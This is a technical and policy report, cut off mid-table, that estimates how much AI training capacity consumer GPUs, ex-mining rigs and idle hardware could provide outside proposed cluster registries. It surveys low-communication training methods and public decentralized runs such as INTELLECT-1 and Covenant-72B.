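# Consumer GPUs, crypto-mining fleets and idle hardware as a source of AI training capacity

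## What a cluster registry covers and what training needs from hardware

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and AI companies do nearly all of it on specialized chips packed together in data centers. Several proposals to regulate or pause advanced AI rely on this concentration. They would have governments keep a cluster registry, an official list of computing sites above a size threshold. Owners would have to report these sites and may face inspection, and governments could use the list to shut the sites down in an emergency. But much of the world's computing hardware would not be on the list. Gamers own powerful graphics cards (GPUs, the family of chips from which most AI hardware descends), cryptocurrency miners bought many more, and universities and small firms have machines that sit idle at night. Engineers have already trained models by linking scattered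 machines over the internet. How much training could this hardware do if governments shut down the registered clusters?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) called for a precise estimate of the computing power that people could pool from consumer GPUs and smaller data centers, but did not provide one. The estimate matters to regulators, who like computing power, or "compute", as a way to control AI because it is "detectable, excludable, quantifiable", in the words of *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), and because few companies make the chips. Those properties belong mostly to big sites, because the largest data centers use too much electricity and land to hide, while a graphics card in a bedroom looks like any other.

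*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That conclusion follows only if unregistered hardware is plentiful and good at training, and one can try to measure both.

### Where two proposals draw the line

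In his January 2025 essay *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed that the world acquire the ability to cut available compute by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. This "soft pause" would deliberately spare consumer devices. Buterin preferred to make people legally liable for harm that AI does, and would turn to hardware only if convinced that liability was too weak. The pause is meant to gain time, and he thought a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

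He mentioned registering hardware and verifying its location as ways to do it, then outlined a more elaborate method. Each industrial AI chip would carry a security component that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work on every device or on none, so a government could not secretly exempt its own army.

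Consumer hardware stays outside the scheme. Buterin wanted to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", and he did not want to force harsh measures on small countries. Aiming to cut 90–99% of compute, rather than all of it, leaves room for both exceptions. He also counted the nuisance of the weekly check-in as a merit, since it would make people resist extending the scheme to their own machines. But the exemption limits the cut. If consumer devices held 5% of the world's usable compute, idling every industrial chip would remove only 95%.

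Buterin still held to the idea when US Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a halt to building large AI data centers. He answered that a "pause button" for later would do more good than slowing down now, as Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025). According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he also supported distinguishing very large clusters from consumer AI hardware.

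He did not say in the essay how big a machine must be to count as industrial. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set a low threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty measures the size of training runs in FLOP and the speed of hardware in H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them done per second. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-center chip, which performs 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers.

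The Scher proposal, a draft treaty, would require owners to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and place it under monitoring. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, while smaller runs would face no requirements. For existing models, it would forbid further training above 10^23 FLOP. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP, but neither law bans training at those sizes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calls the Scher proposal the most restrictive in the literature, so it serves here as the strict end of the range.

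The cluster limit reinforces the training limit, because someone with an unregistered cluster could do small runs easily but would find banned ones very slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which keeps nearly all private owners under the cluster limit. According to the draft's commentary, nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old gaming consoles.

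Under the treaty, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". A cluster can also exceed the limit on memory alone, which is 1,280 gigabytes. On a literal reading, a few hundred strangers who pool their gaming cards to train one model have formed a cluster that somebody must register, though inspectors may not be able to find it. Leakage is training capacity that stays available during a pause because the rules do not cover it or are not enforced on it.

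Both proposals would work only for a limited time. Buterin called his measures "temporary stopgaps" because whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably do five years later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the arithmetic needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. If that continued, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to about one in two and a half years. This is their main reason for restricting AI research as well as chips, since they consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. On that estimate, Buterin's five years looks too short. Threefold gains each year would multiply to about 240 over five years, and supercomputers outperform laptops by far more than that, although progress has sometimes come in jumps.

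### What training asks of a machine

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, chips process a batch of text, work out how each parameter should change to predict that text a little better, apply the changes, and start again with the next batch. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and about four on the way back, when the chips compute the changes. Hence the usual rule for the compute C of a training run:

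C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, a model whose parameters it has published, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38 times the limit in the draft treaty.

Arithmetic speed decides how long that takes. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other chips, so training uses only a share of their theoretical speed, called the utilization. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they call "realistic but optimistic". At that utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need about 150 years for the Llama run, and Meta would have needed roughly 10,000 to finish it in three months. A few unregistered servers are therefore no threat to a ban on training at this scale, but a pool of hundreds of thousands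 of home GPUs might be.

H100-equivalents measure only speed, the easiest property to add up across scattered machines. Scher and colleagues chose the unit because they reasoned that memory and other chip properties matter less than operations per second. That seems right for chips inside a data center, where builders supply enough of everything else. It is a less safe assumption for gaming cards, which together can match a cluster's total FLOP/s and still be unable to do its work.

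Memory is one reason. Training requires storing each parameter, the latest change computed for it, and some running averages used to calculate the next change. A common recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters needs 160 gigabytes. Two 80-gigabyte H100s can just hold that. Seven 24-gigabyte gaming cards can too, but with hardly any space left for intermediate results. Llama 3.1-405B needs about 6.5 terabytes, or 81 H100s, just to fit in memory. Fast memory is also expensive, often making up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues.

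The simplest way to distribute training is data parallelism, in which every node (one participant's unit of hardware, from a single card to a server with eight or more chips) holds the whole model and trains it on different data. The model must therefore fit in one node's memory, however many nodes join. Rahman points out that pools of small nodes tend to train models that are too small for the compute they use. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next node. This allows larger models but requires more network traffic.

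Home hardware fares worst on network traffic. Copies of a model that train on different data drift apart unless they combine their changes, which they do constantly in ordinary training. Chips in a data center update each other several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Their links carry 400 gigabits per second or more, while a home connection may carry 100 megabits per second, about 4,000 times less. For the model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of changes at two bytes each is 20 gigabytes. A data-center link can send that in 0.4 seconds. A home connection would take about 27 minutes and would have to send a new set after every batch, so the graphics card would spend nearly all its time waiting.

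Distance also adds delay. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, told Transformer that every connection along the route adds a fixed time for loading and unloading data, and that light in a fiber travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Erdil concluded that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was "almost impossible" because the internet is too slow and too unreliable. How much the slow speed matters depends on how often nodes must exchange data. In low-communication training, nodes work separately for many steps and only occasionally exchange compressed updates. Kryś and colleagues report that this can make synchronization up to 500 times less demanding.

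The unreliability of home computers matters as much as their slowness. They crash, lose their connection, or drop out because somebody wants to play a game. A company with all its hardware in one building can send a technician to a failed chip, and Rahman adds that chips with shared memory recover more easily from faults and need to save their progress less often. In the simplest form of training, every node waits for all the others before continuing. If each node is available 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that 100 nodes are all available at once is about 37%. For 1,000 nodes it is about 1 in 23,000. A large volunteer pool therefore needs software that keeps training when nodes are missing, and extra hardware can't substitute for it.

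### One owner or many

People use "distributed" and "decentralized" training almost interchangeably, which causes confusion. The publication Transformer, for instance, uses "decentralized" for a company that splits a run across its own data centers. Kryś, Sharma and Egan proposed a clearer distinction. In distributed training, one organization trains a model across several distant sites and coordinates the whole process, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many independent owners contribute hardware over the internet, as they did for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model organized by the startup Prime Intellect. The strict definition of decentralized training also excludes any central coordinator, but Kryś and colleagues concede that no project has achieved this. In practice, then, the two differ in the number of independent owners.

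Large companies spread training across sites because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. The biggest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and forecasts for 2030 run to 5 gigawatts or more. Decentralized projects do so because they want models that no large company controls.

When a company links five enormous data centers, all five are in the registry. The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies owned enough data-center capacity for frontier models, even across multiple sites, so a regulator would have few owners to watch. This does not hold for decentralized training, where the hardware for one run may belong to thousands of owners, none of whom has anything large enough to declare.

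Four pools of hardware could supply such a run, or are often said to. Home GPUs are the most numerous, but they have the least memory, along with the slow links and erratic hours just described. The GPUs that mined Ethereum are mostly the same kind of card, but miners racked them together by the hundred, and Ethereum's switch away from mining in September 2022 ended their main use. A shed full of them might well need registering under the draft treaty, because 54 cards with 24 gigabytes each in one building exceed the memory limit. Bitcoin mining sites use ASICs, chips built for a single calculation and useless for training. An owner can install new AI chips at these sites, which offer land, buildings and above all a large supply of electricity. Idle professional GPUs in workstations, university labs and small server rooms come closest to what a frontier developer would use, and many of them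 are in groups too small for any registry yet proposed to cover.

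## Experiments on training over slow connections

Whichever of these pools a group used, most of its machines would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years with ordinary data parallelism and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

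DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 batches. After each one, every node has to send its changes for all the parameters and receive the combined changes. At 32 bits per parameter, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 720,000 seconds, or about 8 days

and 235,000 exchanges of 8 days each come to about 5,000 years.

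This calculation counts only network time. It ignores memory, though each node would need about 11 terabytes to hold the model at 16 bytes per parameter. By the same arithmetic, keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The total time spent exchanging data depends on the number of exchanges, the number of values in each, the bits per value and the speed of the connection. Participants can do little about their connection speed, but researchers have reduced the other three and found ways to keep chips working during an exchange.

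### Synchronizing less often

The largest saving in communication comes from letting each node train alone for a while before it synchronizes with the others. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trace this idea to 1993 and note that it has been reinvented several times since, under names such as local SGD and federated averaging. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind adapted it to language models in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication". Most later methods build on DiLoCo.

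Suppose M nodes each hold a copy of the model, and call the shared parameters θ. In each round, every node starts from θ and takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, without contacting anyone. Node m ends up with parameters θ_m. It then works out how far it has moved:

Δ_m = θ − θ_m

Researchers call this difference a pseudo-gradient. A true gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters for one batch, whereas Δ_m sums up the result of hundreds of batches. The nodes exchange these differences and average them:

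Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

Finally comes the outer update, which produces the shared parameters for the next round. The simplest version is θ_new = θ − Δ, and a little algebra shows that this just averages the parameters of all the nodes. DiLoCo does something slightly cleverer. It keeps a running total v of past pseudo-gradients (its "momentum") and moves further in directions on which successive rounds agree:

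v_new = μv + Δ

θ_new = θ − η(Δ + μv_new)

The nodes communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, which reduces traffic by a factor of H. The optimizer that combines their updates commonly uses a momentum (μ) of 0.9 and a learning rate (η) of 0.7.

In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues took a 150-million-parameter model already trained for 24,000 steps and trained it for another 64,000 on eight nodes, which exchanged updates every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data parallelism with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. In the DeepSeek example, exchanging updates every 500 steps would reduce the 5,000 years to ten.

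How long nodes can safely train alone is less settled than that result suggests. In the 2023 experiments, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) at the startup Pluralis Research got much worse results in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on eight nodes. After 10 billion tokens, DiLoCo's perplexity was 18.65 with exchanges every 100 steps, 22.67 at 500 steps and 28.17 at 1,000. These runs lasted only about 19,000 steps, so at the longest interval the nodes exchanged updates only 19 times. The increase in perplexity would probably be smaller in a longer run.

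The two groups also disagree about how model size affects tolerance of long intervals. Koneputugodage and colleagues saw almost no harm from long intervals in a model with 160 million parameters, but clear harm at 600 million. Charles and colleagues found that larger models cope better with long intervals than small ones, though they tested no interval above 300 steps. They also adjusted the outer learning rate (η above) for each interval, while Koneputugodage and colleagues kept DiLoCo's usual settings throughout, which may explain the difference. On this evidence, an interval of 100 to 300 steps seems safe, while the 500 steps used for the ten-year figure are riskier.

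### Sending less, and sending it in the background

Nodes can also send each value with fewer bits. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, cut pseudo-gradients from 32 bits per value to 4, with one bit for the sign and three for the size, which allows only eight possible sizes. They found no loss of quality, even in models with a billion parameters or more. Nodes use the 4-bit values only for sending, and still compute their gradients and add up the values they receive in full precision. In the running example, sending 4-bit values cuts the ten years to about 15 months.

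Another way is to send only the values that matter most. *SparseLoCo*, the method that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced, has each node send only the k largest entries of its pseudo-gradient, and in few bits. Done naively, this would throw away every small change forever, including small changes that always point the same way and would add up to something. So each node keeps a record of what it has not yet sent, e_m, and adds new changes to it. This is error feedback:

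e_m ← βe_m + Δ_m

s_m = Q(Top-k(e_m))

e_m ← e_m − s_m

Top-k keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, Q rounds the kept entries to a few bits, and s_m is what the node sends. The number β is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes old leftovers fade. Suppose a parameter changes by 1 in every round, and only entries of at least 4 are large enough to send. With β = 1, the node sends nothing for that parameter for three rounds, then sends the accumulated change of 4 in the fourth. The node also keeps the rounding error and sends it later.

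Sending a quarter of the entries would cut the time in the DeepSeek example to less than four months, plus some extra time to send their positions. Covenant-72B, a public training run of a 72-billion-parameter model, used SparseLoCo.

Streaming DiLoCo also reduces the time nodes spend waiting for data exchanges. In the original method, all nodes stop, exchange the entire model, and resume. Douillard and Donchev's group split the model into fragments of several layers each and exchanged each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, the nodes exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Total traffic is unchanged, but it comes in smaller bursts, so a slower connection is enough. The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined result arrives a few steps later, each node blends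 it with the version it has been training in the meantime.

In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, this method kept chips computing 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second. Data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second for the same result. Even 1 gigabit per second is about 17 times a typical home upload speed, but this comparison overstates the bandwidth gaming cards would need, because the simulated nodes were groups of fast data-center chips. Charles and colleagues, who used the same simulator, assumed that one training step of a 10-billion-parameter model took 0.8 seconds. A gaming card takes far longer per step, so it has updates to send less often.

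The Pluralis simulations are a better guide to home conditions because Koneputugodage and colleagues assumed one graphics processor per node and ordinary consumer connections. When eight nodes trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with data parallelism, their processors spent 1% of their time computing. DiLoCo, with exchanges every 100 steps and no compression, raised that to 36% at 100 Mbps and 53% at 200 Mbps. However, the processors were 40-gigabyte A100s, which are data-center chips with more memory than nearly any gaming card.

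These methods also need extra memory. A DiLoCo node stores the last shared parameters and the momentum in addition to what normal training requires, and Douillard and Donchev's group put the increase at 66%. But the node can keep the additional data in the computer's main memory and fetch each fragment when it is needed. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that reduces the extra load on the chip's own memory to about 2%.

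### Nodes that lag or disappear

All the methods so far make every node wait for the slowest one at each exchange, but a thousand home computers would almost never all be available at once. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this requirement. Groups of chips called learners train without stopping, while a central program, the syncer, collects fragments from them and sends back updated ones. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one. If time remains before the next exchange, it allows a short grace period for others to report. A learner that misses the round only fails to contribute to that round's update, and it picks up the current parameters later.

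The grace period was important. The team mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips, so that the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest, and then varied the speeds by another 10%. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one and allowed no grace period, the chips were always busy, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the chips stayed fully busy and the score recovered to 37.0.

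The team also simulated hardware failures at the scale of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, which means a failure about every 26 seconds. Eight learners did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a version of data parallelism that can keep running with fewer chips. The 5-billion-parameter models produced by the two methods scored about equally well.

A smaller experiment is closer to the case of idle hardware. Four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model continuously, and up to twelve more joined part of the time, to imitate machines that are free only at night. Total compute stayed the same, and the extra learners cut training time by 38%. With data parallelism, the same extra learners cut it by only 20%, and a single part-time learner made training take 7% longer than with none, because adding it took time. So software can make good use of machines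 that come and go. But the learners were groups of data-center chips, which failed far less often than a home gaming PC is switched off.

Gossip methods don't use a central program. In the basic version, nodes pair off at random and each pair averages its parameters. If four nodes hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12, one round can give 2, 2, 10 and 10, and a second round with new partners gives 6 everywhere. One random round multiplies the squared disagreement between M nodes by (M − 2) / [2(M − 1)] on average, which is close to one half in a large pool. A failed connection disrupts only one pair's exchange.

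Koneputugodage and colleagues combined gossip with DiLoCo. Each node starts its next round immediately from its own latest parameters while the average over all nodes is computed in the background. At the end of the round, the node applies its changes to that average. In simulation at 200 Mbps, the chips were computing 100% of the time, and processing a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. Perplexity after 30 billion tokens was 15.91, against 15.52 for DiLoCo and 14.85 for data parallelism. Having pairs of nodes also exchange their latest changes lowered it to 15.60, but the nodes have to wait for that exchange.

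These gains may not hold in larger pools. With sixteen nodes instead of eight, DiLoCo's perplexity after 10 billion tokens rose from 18.65 to 19.99, while that of the version using only pairwise exchanges rose from 19.37 to 22.24. Gossip reduces the time nodes spend waiting for each other, but it lets their copies of the model diverge more, and this divergence grows with the number of nodes.

### Splitting one model across many cards

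The methods above are all forms of data parallelism, which rules out large models on gaming cards. Pipeline parallelism avoids this limit because each node holds only a few layers. Nodes send their intermediate results (activations) forward, then send the corresponding corrections (gradients) back during the backward pass.

Pipeline training sends little data between nodes relative to the arithmetic it does. A model of width n represents each token as a list of n numbers. A typical layer has about 12n² parameters, so training it on one token takes about 72n² operations, while the node holding it sends only n numbers forward and n back. Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic but quadruples the arithmetic. Max Ryabinin and colleagues called this the square-cube law in their 2023 work on SWARM, a system for pipeline training over the internet. Epoch AI concludes from it that slow links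 are less of a problem for larger models.

The square-cube law assumes that each node keeps the same number of layers as the model widens, which requires more memory per node. A gaming card's memory is fixed. If the card is already full and layer width doubles, it holds fewer layers and does the same arithmetic per token as before, but its traffic doubles. Widening the model therefore increases the card's traffic relative to its computation instead of reducing it.

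Without compression, a card on a 60 Mbps line would sit idle about 94% of the time in the following example. Suppose a 24-gigabyte card holds five layers of a model of width 4,096. These layers have about a billion parameters, which fill 16 gigabytes. If the card sustains 50 trillion FLOP/s, it can process about 8,300 tokens per second. But it must upload 8,192 numbers for each token, at 2 bytes each, and the line can carry that for only about 460 tokens per second.

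Pluralis's method, Protocol Models, trains the model so that its activations always lie in a small subspace shared by both nodes. The sender then needs to transmit only the coordinates within that subspace. According to Epoch AI, the method shrinks activations by up to 100 times, and Pluralis used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. At 100 times, a list of 4,096 numbers would shrink to about 41. The line in the example above could then carry about 46,000 tokens per second, and the card would become the bottleneck again.

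Cards that hold the same layers still have to synchronize, but only for those layers. In the example, they exchange a billion parameters each time, however large the whole model is. The weak point is delay, because every batch has to pass through every stage in turn. A missing stage halts the pipeline unless another node has the same layers and can take over. SWARM therefore assigns several nodes to each stage and reroutes work when one drops out.

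### Why reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware

Reinforcement learning tolerates slow connections better than any other part of training. Developers use it after the main training, mainly to improve a model's reasoning. The model generates many attempts at the same problem, a program scores them, and training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Writing the attempts takes most of the chips' time. It needs fewer operations than the update, but the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for every token it writes, which is slow. The work is easy to distribute because nodes that write attempts don't need to communicate with each other. They also need less memory than nodes that train, around 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

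A writing node sends back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a home line uploads in a few thousandths of a second. Downloading new parameters takes much longer, about 85 minutes at 100 Mbps for a model with 32 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, nodes therefore keep writing with a version that is often two to five updates old while the next one downloads.

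Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from the existing 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in the run. These nodes generated attempts, and a smaller group of machines updated the model. The organizers discarded groups of attempts that all earned the same score, because the model can't learn from them. The nodes therefore had to generate more attempts for each update, and they supplied about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

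This result is more awkward for a pause than slow progress in ordinary training would be. A pool that could never train a strong model from scratch might still improve one whose parameters are already public. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses this with a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. But someone still has to run the training updates, and INTELLECT-2 used dedicated machines for that.

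### What many nodes cost

A group that uses these methods gets a somewhat worse model than a single cluster would have produced with the same compute. The best measurements of this gap come from Charles and colleagues at Google. They used DiLoCo to train models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight copies of the model and an exchange every 30 steps. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size in each case, and used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, with up to four copies. They measured model quality by the loss on unseen text, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

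| Parameters | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

With only one copy of the model, DiLoCo does better than data parallelism because the outer update improves training even when there are no other copies to communicate with. Adding copies makes the result worse, but less so for larger models. With eight copies, the loss is 3.1% higher than with data parallelism at 90 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion.

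One percent sounds negligible. But loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so winning back one percent is expensive. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of copies:

L ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To keep the loss the same as the number of model copies, M, increases, the parameter count, N, has to grow in proportion to M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about M^0.118. Every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the data grow in proportion to N and compute grows with the square of N. Compute therefore has to grow in proportion to about M^0.236, which means eight copies need 1.6 times as much compute as one.

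Epoch AI used the same study to put the factor at 1.5, and extended it to a pool of 10,000 nodes. If every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, a pool of 10,000 nodes (8^4.43) would need about six times the compute of a single cluster (1.5^4.43) to produce an equally good model.

The result is sensitive to the starting point. Using the fitted formula directly gives almost 9, while using only the 2.4-billion-parameter models, where the penalty for going from one copy to eight is a factor of about 1.34, gives less than 4. These figures all assume that the trend continues far outside the range the study tested, since 10,000 copies are more than thirteen doublings from one and eight copies are only three. Charles and colleagues also tried other formulas, and the one that best predicted their held-out results has M in the exponent of N. It fits well up to eight copies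 but gives absurd values at 10,000.

The few experiments with more than eight nodes are not encouraging. Douillard and colleagues tested up to 64 nodes in 2023. Each node did a fixed number of steps, so more nodes meant more total compute. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 nodes and 14.96 with 64, so four times the compute brought no improvement. The model had only 150 million parameters and may have had little left to learn. When Koneputugodage and colleagues went from eight nodes to sixteen with the same total data, DiLoCo's loss rose by 2.4%, about three times what the Google formula predicts for a doubling. They did not adjust their settings for the larger pool, so some of that increase is avoidable. Sixfold is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but it could easily be too low.

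Batch size also makes it hard to add more copies of the model. In the Google results, the best total batch grows only with about the cube root of the number of copies. Going from 8 copies to 10,000 would make the best batch about 11 times larger but split it among 1,250 times as many copies, so each would get less than a hundredth of its former share. At some point each card gets too little text per step to stay busy, and the organizers have to accept a larger batch than is good for the model.

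The penalty depends on the number of copies of the model, and one copy can be split across several cards. Suppose the owners of 10,000 cards arranged them in pipelines of 100, each holding one copy. The pool would then have 100 copies, and the penalty would be about 2.5 instead of 6 by Epoch AI's rule. The pool could also train a far larger model than fits on one card. But every batch would have to cross a hundred home connections in each direction, with heavily compressed activations, and Epoch AI cautions that many of these techniques remain untested at scale or in combination.

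## What public training runs over the internet have achieved

Since 2024, several groups have used these methods to train language models over the real internet, on hardware with many owners. Their largest runs depended on data-center chips. Pluralis-8B, the best test of consumer cards so far, used about an eighteenth as much compute as the largest run. The company that organized Pluralis-8B probably supplied more than half of its computing speed.

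### Runs for approved participants

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens in 2024. That takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The startup used an open-source version of DiLoCo and software that let machines join or leave during the run, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*.

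The run used powerful machines, peaking at 14 nodes with 112 H100s in total, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Only approved participants could join. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that members of the public who wanted to help Prime Intellect at that stage had to rent H100s that the company had selected, for around $20 an hour. Their contributions added money to the run, but no hardware that would have been missing from a registry.

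Nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. On all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran, the finished model scored below Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model trained with about 40% more compute.

Another startup, Nous Research, trained a 15-billion-parameter model over the internet and livestreamed the run, as VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* reported. Nous then built a network called Psyche for larger runs. The company's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche as a way to use the "enormous amounts of computing power" that sit idle around the world. But Psyche's first large model, Consilience, was also trained by approved participants. It has 40 billion parameters, and the version that Lidin and colleagues tested had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP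 of training compute.

Consilience therefore used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all seven benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. Nous was still working on the project, so a later version may be better, and the data or training settings, rather than the network, may have caused the low scores. Still, the result is a reason not to judge pooled runs by FLOP alone.

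Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, the reinforcement learning run with more than 800 nodes, started from a capable model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. The run therefore provides little evidence of how large a model scattered machines could train from scratch.

### Covenant-72B

The largest of these runs by compute produced Covenant-72B, which was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. Lidin and colleagues, most of them at the startup Covenant AI, trained the model and published the results in March 2026. The run was permissionless, meaning that anyone with qualifying hardware could join without being approved by name. The cryptocurrency network Bittensor rewarded participants whose updates improved the model.

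To qualify, however, a participant needed at least eight B200s, which are newer NVIDIA data-center chips. NVIDIA rates each B200 at about 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so eight of them equal about 18 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to register that machine before connecting it to anything.

In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged heavily compressed updates, which took 70 seconds on average. Downloads were limited to 500 Mbps and uploads to 110 Mbps, speeds that many homes with fiber connections could match. The chips spent 94.5% of the time in the training phase, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, even though the model was seven times larger.

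Utilization during training was about 24%, which is a different measure from the 94.5%. Each participant processed 30 batches of 192 sequences per round, with 2,048 tokens in each sequence. That is 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, or about 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s from eight chips with a combined theoretical speed of 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Utilization was lower for participants who used more than eight chips.

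The organizers used updates from at most 20 participants per round, and from 16.9 on average. At least 70 different participants contributed during the run. An average of 24.4 were submitting updates at any time, so the organizers discarded about 30% of the updates they received. They did this partly to keep spare participants who could replace anyone who dropped out, and partly to guard against copied or low-quality work. Even so, they had fewer participants than planned. About halfway through, they had to stop lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps, because the schedule would otherwise have ended before the model had seen enough text.

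With an average of 16.9 participants, each round covers about 200 million tokens, so 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruptions. Over 80 days, the run would have averaged about 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. An H100 at 40% utilization delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the run's average speed was equivalent to that of roughly 170 H100s in one data center.

The resulting model compares well with older models trained in data centers. The table gives some of the scores Lidin and colleagues measured, as percentages of correct answers, with compute calculated by the usual rule. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the sensible ending to a short text. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model that the open-source project LLM360 trained in a conventional cluster.

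| Model | Trained over | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 1.0 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
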